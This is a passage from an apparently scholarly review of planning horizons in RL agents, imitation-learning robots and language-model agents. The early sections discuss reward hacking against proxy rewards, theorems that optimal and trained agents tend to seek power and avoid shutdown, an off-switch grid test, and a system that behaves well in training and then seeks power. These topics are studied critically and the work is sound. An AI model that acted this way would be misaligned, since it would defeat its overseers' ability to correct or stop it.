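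A simple check of the proxies would not have given much warning either. In most of the environments, the proxy and the true reward rose and fell together, even for agents that exploited the difference between them. Pan and colleagues also tested detectors that compared an agent's choices with those of a smaller, trusted agent, but each did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

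Pan and colleagues varied network size, training time, the precision of the agents' actions and the quality of their observations. They did not study the discount factor, so their experiments give no evidence that a longer horizon caused the exploits. The agents may still have needed some foresight, because a stopped car lowers the average speed at first and the benefit comes only as other cars drive past without slowing down. Foresight mattered more clearly in the COVID task, where larger networks brought in restrictions earlier and so kept both infections and later restrictions low. The proxy reward left out the political damage from imposing rules before people could see a need for them. Retraining the large networks with lower discount factors would show how much these behaviours depended on the horizon.

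### Why many goals favour keeping options open

The sensor example depends on one particular flaw in a reward, but some detours help with almost any goal. A robot that has been switched off can't fetch coffee, tidy a room or win a race, so whatever its goal, it may do better by staying on. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned this intuition into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

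Suppose a robot at a fork can go left, which shuts it off permanently, or right, into a corridor that leads to two rooms, where it can stay in either. Four different rewards can be assigned to the off state, the corridor and the two rooms in 24 ways, and the robot receives a state's reward for every step it spends there. With a discount factor of γ = 0, only the next step counts, so the robot compares the off state with the corridor, and going right is better in 12 of the 24 cases. With γ close enough to 1, the single step in the corridor hardly matters, so the robot compares the off state with the better of the two rooms, and going right is better in 16 cases. With ten rooms instead of two, going right would be better in 10 of every 11 cases.

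The proof uses the same kind of counting. Swapping the off state's reward with a room's turns any reward function that makes the off state best into one that makes going right best. Turner and colleagues call all the reward functions that such swaps can make from a given one an *orbit*. When they write that "most" reward functions favour an action, they mean that within every orbit, at least as many favour it as favour the alternative.

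They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to achieve different goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the largest total discounted reward an agent can collect from s onwards under a given reward function, and the average is taken over many reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in s, which the agent cannot influence, and the factor in front converts the total to a reward per step. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random draws.

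Some of the results hold at any discount factor, but only in environments where one choice offers an exact copy of the other's options, usually with extra ones. The results that apply more widely, including the one about shutdown, are for γ = 1, where the agent maximises its average reward over an endless future. In Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost stays in one "game over" state forever, while a living player can still reach thousands of others. Most ways of assigning rewards to those states therefore favour staying alive, though few of them resemble the game's actual scoring. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents with discount factors just below 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

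Turner and colleagues also describe an environment in which going to the state with more POWER would be a detour for most reward functions. POWER is an average over goals, so a few goals with very high returns can raise a state's POWER even if most goals don't require going there.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

These theorems describe the best behaviour for a given reward, but not how an agent comes to have a goal. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to fill part of this gap.

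Krakovna and Kramar start from the premise that training only partly determines an agent's goal. In an earlier experiment, researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which it earned a reward for reaching a coin that always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" had fitted its training equally well. Krakovna and Kramar define the *training-compatible goal set* as all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal.

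They then imagine the agent in a new situation, from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. One available action shuts it down. Training never tested the rewards of these new states, so swapping two of those rewards produces another goal compatible with training. If a goal makes shutdown the best choice, its shutdown reward can be swapped with the reward of a state the agent can keep returning to. Staying on then becomes the better choice, because the agent can collect the large reward repeatedly instead of only once.

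This works if the discounted visits to the other place add up to more than one. Say the agent gets there k steps later than it would have reached shutdown, and then stays. The visits add up to

γᵏ + γᵏ⁺¹ + γᵏ⁺² + … = γᵏ/(1−γ)

This is more than 1 for a place ten steps further away once γ exceeds about 0.84, and for a place 100 steps further away once γ exceeds about 0.97. If n places meet this condition, at least n/(n+1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or at least 90% if n is nine. Raising the discount factor therefore lets more distant places meet the condition and raises the share of goals that lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

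The calculation also assumes that no reward is negative. An agent that expected only penalties could do better by being shut down, so it might seek out the off switch.

### The off switch on a grid

One of Leike and colleagues' grid tests gives an agent a reason to disable its off switch. To reach its goal, the agent must pass through a corridor square where, half the time, it is interrupted and held until the episode ends. A button elsewhere disables the interruption. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the direct route takes 8 steps and earns 42 points if the agent isn't interrupted, while the detour via the button takes 12 steps and earns 38.

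An interrupted agent loses a point per step for up to 100 steps. Without discounting, the direct route is worth (42 − 100)/2 = −29 points on average, while the detour always earns 38. Leike and colleagues want the agent to take the direct route anyway and accept the interruption, so their hidden score counts only episodes without an interruption.

Even a fairly short horizon is enough to make the detour worthwhile. The detour delays the goal by four steps and doubles the chance of reaching it, so if only the goal mattered, it would be worthwhile when the discount factor γ satisfied γ⁴ > 1/2, or γ above about 0.84. Including the penalty for each step barely changes this threshold, which corresponds to an effective horizon of only about six steps. Leike and colleagues' agents used γ = 0.99, well above it.

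Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of agent on their tests. Both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but neither did well on the hidden score in tests where the reward and score differed, including this one. The researchers note that an agent's learning method can matter, as well as how far ahead it counts rewards. On-policy algorithms learn from the results of what the agent actually did, so interruptions lower their estimate of the route where these occur. Off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning estimate what the best actions would earn if the agent could carry them out. Earlier theoretical work found that Q-learning neither seeks nor avoids interruptions that work by overriding the agent's action. The grid test is harder because the interruption traps the agent in a square.

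Çağatan and Zhao's results with language models show that such a test is easy to misread. Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 41.3 on the hidden score, close to the maximum, because it walked straight through the interruption square. Its reasoning showed that it left the off switch alone because it did not know there was one. It mistook the marker on the square for an object to collect, and after an interruption it concluded that it must have picked the object up.

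### How far the theorems reach

Real agents are never optimal, so a theorem about optimal policies might tell us little about them. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends some of the results to policies whose returns fall slightly short of the best possible. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement of near-optimality and requires only that the decision procedure be *retargetable*, meaning that a change in its settings, such as its reward function, can change what it chooses. If there are more ways to redirect it towards staying on than towards shutdown, most settings lead it to stay on. The condition covers many kinds of decision-making, including some that learn from experience. This is a good reply to the objection about optimality, but it still counts all the settings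 in an orbit equally.

Designers choose rewards deliberately, so at the fork a designer could give the off state the highest reward, which is one of the eight cases that favour going left. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that it may be hard to find rewards that avoid harmful power-seeking and still do what the designer wants. Krakovna and Kramar's argument adds a second difficulty, which is that even a carefully chosen reward leaves the agent's goal undetermined in states that training never visits. But Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set. If engineers often shut the agent down during training and reward it for cooperating, "stop when told to" is a simple rule that fits the data, and training may well favour it over more complicated ones. The share n/(n+1) would then be a poor guide to what the agent does in a new situation.

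Avoiding an off switch also falls far short of taking over. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for artificial agents seeking power and permanently disempowering humanity needs a strong claim about how widely agents will pursue power, and that Turner and colleagues' theorems, among others, do not establish that claim. The fork illustrates part of the difficulty, because a robot that goes right keeps two rooms available, but nothing in the calculation requires it to take anything from anyone.

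*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a more limited position, accepting that power is useful for a wide range of goals but arguing that this often predicts little about behaviour. In many situations, no option clearly gives an agent more power than another. The prediction is more useful when an agent has a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. On this view, how much power the agent could gain matters as well as how far ahead its rewards count.

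Perhaps the most serious doubt is whether trained agents pursue rewards in the way the theorems assume. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Turner, who led the work on the original theorems, has argued that trained policies do not optimise reward. Training uses reward to adjust a network, and the result may be a collection of habits that earned reward, without any representation of the reward or aim of getting it. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns some goal, though it need not be the training reward. This is hard to check. Even with access to OpenAI Five's memory, Raiman and colleagues could establish only that it contained information about the next minute or so.

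*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training might not remove power-seeking even if people penalised it whenever they saw it. A capable system with harmful goals could behave well for as long as it expected to be penalised, then seek power once training was over. Its good behaviour would earn high rewards, so training would reinforce the goals behind it. This is possible, but it requires a system that already has such goals and gives up immediate gains for what it can do after training. A discount factor applied within a single game does not directly reward that patience, because nothing that happens after the game counts. The system would have to acquire longer-term goals in some other way.

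*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) called the empirical evidence for power-seeking weak and suggested that the models of the time might not have been capable or goal-directed enough to show it. Researchers have since caught language-model agents exploiting their tests in many ways, but an agent can do this without trying to gain power. *The Veto Variable* still calls it an open question whether the most advanced systems internally treat being shut down as a bad outcome.

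## From 2023: robot policies that commit to longer action sequences

Robots that learn by imitation need neither a world model nor a reward. A person steers the robot through a task many times by remote control, and a neural network learns to predict the person's next action from the camera images and joint positions. The robot then uses the trained network as its policy. Researchers call the simplest version behaviour cloning, because it only fits the network to the recordings.

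The recordings cover only situations the demonstrator got into. If the robot's hand drifts a centimetre to one side of a cup handle, the network may have seen few examples of how to get back, since a skilled demonstrator rarely drifts that far. Its next action is then more likely to be wrong, and a wrong action takes the hand even further from anything in the recordings.

### How mistakes add up over a task

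Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has T steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1, and the policy picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations the demonstrator encountered. Write J for the expected total cost. Then

J(policy) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε

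One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from how long a mistake's effects can last. With an error rate of 0.001, a 100-step task can have the equivalent of up to 10 extra completely failed steps. A 1,000-step task can have up to 1,000, which means failing from start to finish.

A method called DAgger, from Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, gives a better guarantee. The robot runs its own policy, the demonstrator supplies the right action for each state it reached, and the network trains again on all the data so far. If ε now stands for the error rate in the states that the policy itself reaches, then

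J(policy) ≤ J(demonstrator) + uTε

where u is the most extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1, the same numbers give an extra cost of at most 0.1.

This hundredfold improvement depends on mistakes being reversible. If the robot knocks a glass off the table, even the demonstrator can't undo the mistake, so u may be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) showed that in the worst case, algorithms that query the demonstrator cannot improve on behaviour cloning.

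Later work revised the quadratic bound in both directions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found conditions under which the length of the task stops mattering. With n demonstrations, the imitator's shortfall in reward is at most a constant times

R log|Π| / n

where R is the largest total reward for the whole task and |Π| is the number of policies the network could represent. T does not appear. The network has to train with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it for giving the demonstrator's action a low probability, and it has to use the same parameters at every step. It must also be able to represent the demonstrator's policy, which must be deterministic. If every step can earn up to 1, R equals T and the shortfall grows linearly. With separate parameters for each step, the quadratic growth returns. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari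 game, imitators did at least as well on longer versions of a task.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) reached a much more pessimistic result. An imitator can copy a chess move exactly but can only approximate a continuous action such as a joint angle. The paper constructs tasks in which disturbances die out by themselves, yet any smooth, deterministic imitator does worse than its training error suggests, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. The demonstrations fit two different systems, and the corrections that stabilise one destabilise the other. In learned world models, errors grew this fast when the system itself amplified them, whereas here the imitator's own corrections amplify them.

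The result has exceptions. Plain behaviour cloning avoids the problem if the demonstrations are spread widely enough over the possible states. More complex imitators, such as those that choose several actions at a time, can also avoid it in these particular constructions. In a simulation of one such system, executing four or eight actions per decision reduced the error, but doing nothing eventually beat every learned policy. The walking robot in Foster and colleagues' tests also had continuous actions, yet its errors did not grow exponentially. Designers therefore have to rule out exponential growth, but it won't occur in every robot.

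### Choosing a block of actions at once

Choosing several actions at a time, or *action chunking*, became popular with a policy called ACT. In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) trained it to do delicate tasks with two inexpensive robot arms. From one observation of the scene, the network outputs target joint positions for the next k steps. The robot carries them out in sequence and then observes the scene again. The network predicts what the demonstrator would have done without simulating the consequences, so the sequence only resembles a plan.

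Each real task took a person 8 to 14 seconds, or 400 to 700 steps at 50 steps per second. With blocks of 100 actions, the robot makes only four to seven decisions. In the 100-step example above, blocks of ten leave ten chances to err instead of 100. If a decision is still wrong one time in 1,000, the worst-case cost falls from 10 to 1. But if a block of ten actions is ten times as likely to contain a mistake as a single action, the worst-case cost stays at 10.

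Zhao and colleagues trained separate policies for different values of k on two simulated tasks, with scripted and with human demonstrations. Average success rose from 1% at k = 1 to 44% at k = 100, then dipped slightly at 200 and 400, where the robot did most of the task without new observations. They attribute the dip to slower reactions and to the difficulty of predicting such long sequences. The experiment can't separate these two causes, because a larger k made the policy both predict further ahead and commit for longer.

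On the real arms, ACT inserted a battery in 96% of 25 trials and opened a small cup in 84%, but threaded a cable tie in only 20%. Success on the cable tie task roughly halved at each stage, from 92% to 40% to 20%, because the gripper closed too early or the tie missed its loop. The black tie was barely visible to the cameras against the black table, a problem that longer action blocks do not fix.

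Switching abruptly from one block to the next can make the arms jerk. Zhao and colleagues smoothed the motion by predicting a new block at every step and averaging all the predictions made for the current moment, with the most weight on the oldest. This added 3.3 percentage points to ACT's success rate. The robot then looks at every step, but its earlier predictions still make it slower to change course.

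### Fewer mistakes, or a substitute for memory?

Zhao and colleagues gave two reasons why blocks might help. First, fewer decisions leave less room for errors to compound. Second, human demonstrators act on information the policy doesn't receive. For instance, a person may pause before inserting a part. A policy that receives only the latest image or two has no record of how long the robot has been still, so the robot may pause forever. A block that includes the end of the pause gets it moving again.

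Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, tested these explanations on four simulated tasks. Their policies always saw two images and predicted 15 actions, and only the number of actions carried out before looking again varied, from one to 15. Policies trained on human demonstrations did best with an intermediate number. With a scripted demonstrator that used only information available to the policy, success was highest when the robot looked again after every action or nearly every action, and fell as the commitment grew. In a furniture-assembly task, adding hidden pauses and repeated alignment movements to the script made intermediate lengths best again.

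The failures of policies that committed to only short action sequences fit this explanation. One robot kept lining up a table leg without inserting it. Another, in a kitchen, headed for a light switch, then turned towards a knob and hit something. Cars that replan every 0.1 seconds can similarly dither between lanes.

Compounding errors mattered less. Even with the scripted demonstrator, a policy trained on only 100 demonstrations did best when it committed to four actions, but this advantage disappeared with 200 or more demonstrations. Three rounds of a DAgger-like procedure changed the best commitment length only slightly. An earlier study by Zhang and colleagues found that long commitments helped even without hidden information, but Zeng and colleagues suspect that it used too little data or too unreliable a demonstrator. The simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues is also evidence that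 memory isn't the whole explanation, because its demonstrator was deterministic and reacted only to the current state.

If short memory is the main problem, a policy with a longer memory should not need to commit to long action sequences. Zeng and colleagues tested this on two real tasks, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and slipping paper into a tight plastic bag. Each figure is the success rate over 20 trials.

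| Task and memory | Commit to 2 actions | Commit to 4 | Commit to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill, 2 images | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| Pill, 8 images | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Paper, 2 images | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Paper, 8 images | 85% | 70% | 55% |

With the longer memory, the policy scored best on both tasks when it committed to two actions at a time instead of eight. The improvement in the best score is less certain, because with 20 trials the confidence intervals for 75% and 90% overlap widely. Extending the memory to 12 images lowered the best scores to 75%, probably because the network needs more data to learn from longer histories.

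### What the robot misses while it acts

Suppose a robot carries out 25 actions per block at 50 actions per second, and its network needs 0.1 seconds to compute each block. If the robot waits for each block, it stands still for 0.1 seconds after every half-second of movement. If a cup starts to slide just after the camera takes a picture, the camera takes the next one after 0.6 seconds and the robot starts its first corrected action after 0.7 seconds. A cup sliding at 20 centimetres per second will have moved 14 centimetres by then.

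The robot can avoid the pauses by computing the next block while it is still moving. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) describes starting this computation early enough for an action to be available at every step. In the example, the robot takes the next picture after 20 actions and switches blocks after 25. This reduces the worst-case reaction time only from 0.7 to 0.6 seconds, because most of the delay comes from committing to a block of actions. *FASTER* (2026) criticises existing real-time methods for concentrating on smooth transitions and often overlooking reaction time.

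The new block is also based on a picture that is already 0.1 seconds old, and it may not join smoothly onto the old one. Designers often make the two blocks agree where they overlap, but this ties the robot more closely to its earlier choice. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) points out that a shorter commitment speeds up reaction but requires more computation and creates more joins.

The best commitment length varies within a task. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) presents a method that adjusts the length for every block, making it longer while the arm reaches across open space and shorter while it grasps or places something. Zeng and colleagues object that such methods trade one weakness against the other without addressing why policies with short commitments fail.

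People depend on quick feedback for delicate work too. Six volunteers took 62% longer to thread a cable tie and separate plastic cups by remote control when Zhao and colleagues cut the control rate from 50 to 5 times per second.

### Household tasks that last for minutes

On long household tasks, robots fail mainly through ordinary mistakes such as a missed grasp, which have more chances to occur as the task gets longer. Some other failures come from the length itself, because the robot loses track of what it has already done.

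The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest held in simulation, includes both kinds. In 2025 its 50 tasks lasted 6.6 minutes on average and up to 14. The winning entry, described in *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025), started from π0.5, a general robot model that outputs blocks of actions. It predicted 30 actions at a time and carried out 26, using the last four to guide the start of the next block. It met 26% of the goal conditions on average and fully completed 11 to 12% of its attempts.

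Clumsy grasping and releasing caused about a third of the failures in the 15 tasks the team examined. Steps in the wrong order and confusion in unfamiliar states were the next most common causes. Longer tasks were harder to finish because they had more steps, but the robot still made partial progress on them, so the team did not consider duration a fundamental obstacle.

Some confusion came from different stages of a task looking alike. A robot holding a radio at the start of a task sees almost the same thing as one about to put it back at the end, so the team added a component that estimates the current stage.

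For the 2026 contest, which had 100 tasks, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues trained one policy for longer and on more demonstrations (*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, 2026). On ten tasks that they reviewed in both years, the rate of full success rose from 20% to 36%. The table shows the number of failed attempts by cause, with an attempt that had several causes divided equally among them.

| Cause of failure | 2025 policy | 2026 policy |
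|---|---|---|
| Poor grasping or placing | 29.8 | 32.2 |
| Wrong order | 13.0 | 6.7 |
| Robot fell | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| Robot stuck | 2.8 | 0 |

Many of the ordering mistakes came from the training data, although they looked like a problem with long tasks. The 2025 data included footage of operators after they had finished, which taught the policy to stop too early. Cutting that footage probably accounts for much of the improvement, but Larchenko and colleagues changed several other things at the same time.

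Grasping failures did not fall, even though the robot seemed better at recovering from them. More attempts now reached the difficult grasps. *Mem4Act* (2026), which counts only the first decisive failure in each attempt, warns of the same effect, since a robot that stalls early never reaches the later steps it might have done in the wrong order. Failure counts like these therefore cannot show how often one type of fault would occur if the others were fixed.

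They also depend on the tasks and the categories. *When Robots Do the Chores* (2026) sorted 301 unmet goals into planning, memory and execution errors and found that execution was the biggest problem, especially handling objects. *HELM* (2026) examined 83 failed attempts by a policy that saw at most eight past images, and attributed 41% to memory, 33% to acting without checking and 26% to poor recovery. It had no category for missed grasps, so any such failure had to be counted as something else. *HeLM* (2026), a separate system despite the similar name, was tested on tasks that require memory. A rival method in those tests failed mostly by stopping at the wrong time (33.3%) or not detecting something it needed to (20.2%), while low-level control accounted for only 2.2%.

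### Recovering from a slip

The harm from an ordinary slip depends on whether the robot can recover from it. In the earlier example of Shakey's uncorrected plans, all twenty actions succeeded only about 36% of the time. A robot that could correct half of its failed actions would raise that to 60%.

Most demonstrations contain few examples of recovering from mistakes. In the data for the BEHAVIOR Challenge, whenever an operator failed a step, the simulator went back to the start of that step, so the recordings include almost no corrections. The 2025 robot often got stuck after closing its gripper on empty air. Its designers added a rule that reopened the gripper if it was closed at a stage where the demonstrators had never closed it. This roughly doubled success on selected tasks where missed grasps were common.

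Outside supervision can also help. *VoLo* (2026) combines a robot policy with a vision-language model that monitors for failures and chooses what to do next. The combined system recovered in 38 of the 70 attempts where something went wrong (54%), while π0.5 alone recovered in 11 of 86 (13%). *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) found that ACT rarely recovered on a small robot arm, while π0.5 did better. Both policies choose actions in blocks, so chunking alone does not explain the difference.

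Training on corrections, as DAgger recommends, has proved hard to extend to many tasks. In the 2026 contest, Larchenko and colleagues used scripted recoveries to raise success at turning on a radio from about 50% to between 60 and 75%, but found no efficient way to produce them for 100 tasks. Training on all 100 tasks together took less effort and also helped. The resulting policy tried to recover more often than its predecessor, sometimes with the other arm, even though it had not been shown how.

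For 14 tasks on which this policy was weak, the team handed control to GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. Astra practised each task beforehand, then directed the robot by writing short programs. At first it sent short blocks of actions and could not tell afterwards what had happened. The team replaced these with single goals, such as a position for the gripper, and a controller that checked progress 30 times a second. Astra met 64% of the goal conditions on average, compared with 11% for the learned policy, but a typical attempt took about 17 times as long as the simulated events. It still struggled with pouring and precise placement, and it sometimes repeated actions without making progress when a task looked finished but wasn't.

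## 2025 and 2026: language-model agents that work for hours make errors that spread

Language-model agents mostly work in software, and they complete far longer tasks than household robots do. In March 2025, the best model succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person roughly an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated this task length at up to 27 hours for public models and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

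The 27-hour figure comes from a newer and harder set of tasks, so the two numbers give only a rough idea of the growth. The longest tasks are also the hardest to calibrate. When METR (2026) enlarged its earlier set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend to allow for uncertain human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but an error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide a model's task length by 2.3.

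*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes hardly get harder for AI as they get longer. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Work inside companies is also messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time, and calculated that estimates based on METR's scale were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

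These figures measure task length, not how far ahead a model plans. METR counts a task as long only if its parts depend on each other. A thousand one-hour maths problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because many people could work on them in parallel.

### The arithmetic of many steps

Suppose each step of a task succeeds with probability p, and a single failure ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ. It falls to one half when

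n = ln(1/2) / ln p ≈ 0.69 / (1 − p)

| Success per step | Steps at which overall success falls to 80% | Steps at which it falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 22 | 69 |
| 99.5% | 45 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 223 | 693 |

Halving an agent's per-step error rate doubles the length of task it can complete, even when the improvement is only half a percentage point. Sinha and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that progress can therefore look slow on short tests while the length of task agents can complete grows quickly.

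The formula assumes that every step is equally risky, that one failure does not affect the chance of another, and that nothing can be repaired. The first assumption fails in METR's data. GPT-5 had a measured task length of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each of METR's usual six runs per task had an even chance of success, only about 3% of tasks would show six successes or six failures. Much of the difficulty therefore depends on whether a task contains something the model cannot do. Longer tasks are more likely to contain such an obstacle, so success rates would fall with length even if the model never made a careless mistake.

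### When one mistake leads to the next

Sinha and colleagues studied carelessness separately by giving models the complete plan and all the knowledge a task required, so that the models only had to carry it out. The models still failed when the task was long enough, and they made more mistakes when their input contained their own earlier mistakes, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*. A plausible reason is that language models learn to continue text in keeping with what came before, so they tend to follow errors with more errors.

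Larger models were no less prone to errors that spread, but models trained to reason at length before answering were less affected. Performance also improved significantly when Sinha and colleagues showed a model only its most recent turns, which is good evidence that the older turns were doing harm. This remedy works only when the task does not depend on those older turns. Asking a model to check its own work did not fully solve the problem, and it filled the context window faster.

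In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for spreading errors in more realistic work. They collected 2,518 recorded runs in programming, general computer use and scientific data analysis. Human annotators marked the first wrong step of each run, and language models sorted 6,967 mistakes from the programming and computer-use runs by type. In programming, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. For computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. New mistakes, as opposed to those that followed from earlier ones, made up 58% of all mistakes in the first third of a run and 39% in the last third.

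These figures probably overstate how much one mistake causes the next. Mistakes would cluster in the runs with the hardest tasks even if they had no effect on each other. The share of fresh faults must also fall somewhat, because the first mistake in a run can't be inherited. The two language models that classified faults as fresh or inherited agreed only moderately.

The formula overestimates failure because agents can often repair their mistakes. They still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. Feedback mattered most. In their reasoning, programming agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes, but they still solved the task 72% of the time because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved the task only 19% of the time. If those percentages were the chance of repairing each mistake,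 an agent with a 1% error rate per step would reach a 50% chance of failure after about 247 steps in programming and 85 in computer use, compared with 69 if it could repair nothing.

Unrepaired mistakes are hard to spot afterwards. In 84.1% of the failed programming and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct. Rahman and colleagues tested six leading models as judges, and the strongest found the first mistake in fewer than a third of runs. A small model they trained for this task did better. Using it to choose among several attempts by an agent raised the success rate on a set of computer-use tasks from 81.8% to 90.2%.

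*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced the fault behind each of 95 failed runs by teams of agents, using the language model Claude as the annotator. The typical fault occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence in the record contradicted the mistaken belief before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The 88% may overstate how often agents fail to act on such evidence, because the sample contains only failures and leaves out any runs that succeeded because an agent did act.

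Restoring a saved state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again after the restore. Those runs needed a new plan, but the agents, like Shakey's monitor PLANEX, could replan only after detecting that something was wrong.

### Why long tasks are hard to learn

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, found that length alone can disrupt training. They built sets of tasks with the same decision rules and kind of reasoning, differing only in how many actions a solution takes. For Sudoku, they varied the number of empty cells, according to the research index labindex. As the sequences grew longer, training became severely unstable. Agents rarely found a successful sequence, and when they did, it was hard to tell which actions had contributed to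 the success.

An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a five-step task 59% of the time but a 50-step task only 0.5% of the time. If it is rewarded only when the whole solution is correct, a batch of 64 attempts at the 50-step task produces no reward about 72% of the time, and an attempt that fails at the last step gets no more reward than one that fails at the first. *h1* (2025) proves, for a simplified model of this situation, that the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the length of the task. Starting with short tasks and gradually lengthening them avoids this exponential growth.

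Kim and colleagues restored stable training by letting the agent choose larger actions that each bundled several steps. In the example, bundles of five turn 50 steps into ten decisions. If the agent still gets 90% of its decisions right, it succeeds 35% of the time, which gives it plenty of successes to learn from. Dividing the goal into subgoals also helped, and the improvements appeared in Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. When the researchers lengthened the sequences again during training, training eventually collapsed, according to labindex. This is strong evidence that the number of decisions caused the instability.

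Agents trained this way could often handle longer tasks than they had practised. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) reports the opposite result from a different experiment. A small model trained on examples of four-step tasks completed all of those, but only 25% of eight-step tasks and no 16-step tasks.

The simple formula works surprisingly well here. On the eight-step tasks, the model got 68.8% of the steps after the fourth right when it was given a correct record of everything so far. At that rate, it would get four steps in a row right 22% of the time, close to the 25% observed. The model could therefore fail without being misled by its own errors, because the later steps were themselves unfamiliar. It also had to handle more and larger files in the longer tasks, whereas Kim and colleagues kept the decision rules the same at every length. That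 may be why their agents generalised and this one did not.

Training agents on long tasks can cause new errors. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) found that agents trained on the longest examples were the most persistent at recovering from setbacks, but also kept working on problems they had already solved. When asked to write a program that collects data from a web page, the agent often produced a working script, noticed a small formatting flaw and broke the script while correcting it. On another task, it succeeded in three of eight attempts and took 23 rounds on average, while an agent trained on shorter examples succeeded in five of eight and took 13. Eight attempts are too few to establish that the success rates differ, but successful runs also grew longer across all the tasks.

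### Looking ahead instead of step by step

Agents that choose one action at a time can fall into the same traps as early chess programs. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing only how an agent chose its actions, keeping the model and the scoring the same. The agent had to answer questions by following links in a database of facts. To name the river that runs through the birthplace of a book's author, it might go from the book to the author, then to the town, then to the river. A direct link from the book to a river in its plot looks promising but gives the wrong answer.

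An agent choosing step by step takes whichever link has the highest score at that moment, while an agent using lookahead first simulates following each link a little further and adds up the scores along the way. As the number of links required increased, accuracy fell quickly when the agent chose step by step and much more slowly when it looked ahead. Beam search, which keeps several high-scoring paths open at once, improved accuracy only a limited amount because the agent still ranked the paths by the same short-sighted scores.

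The researchers then forced the agent's first choice. All the methods did about equally well when it started with the right link, and all of them failed when it started with a trap. So most of the advantage of looking ahead came from a better first choice. Agents that looked ahead also recovered more often from mistakes they made on their own.

This is the most direct evidence that a longer *planning horizon* makes language-model agents fail less. But the agent could follow any link in simulation and see where it led. An agent about to send an email or change a customer's account has to predict the result, and its predictions may be wrong in the ways described for learned world models. Wang, Wu and colleagues limit the effect of wrong predictions by having the agent replan after every action. With their planner, the small model LLaMA-8B often did better than the much larger GPT-4o reasoning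 step by step. Both models are now old, and newer ones may consider later consequences in their written reasoning without a separate planner.

### Drift and derailment in long jobs

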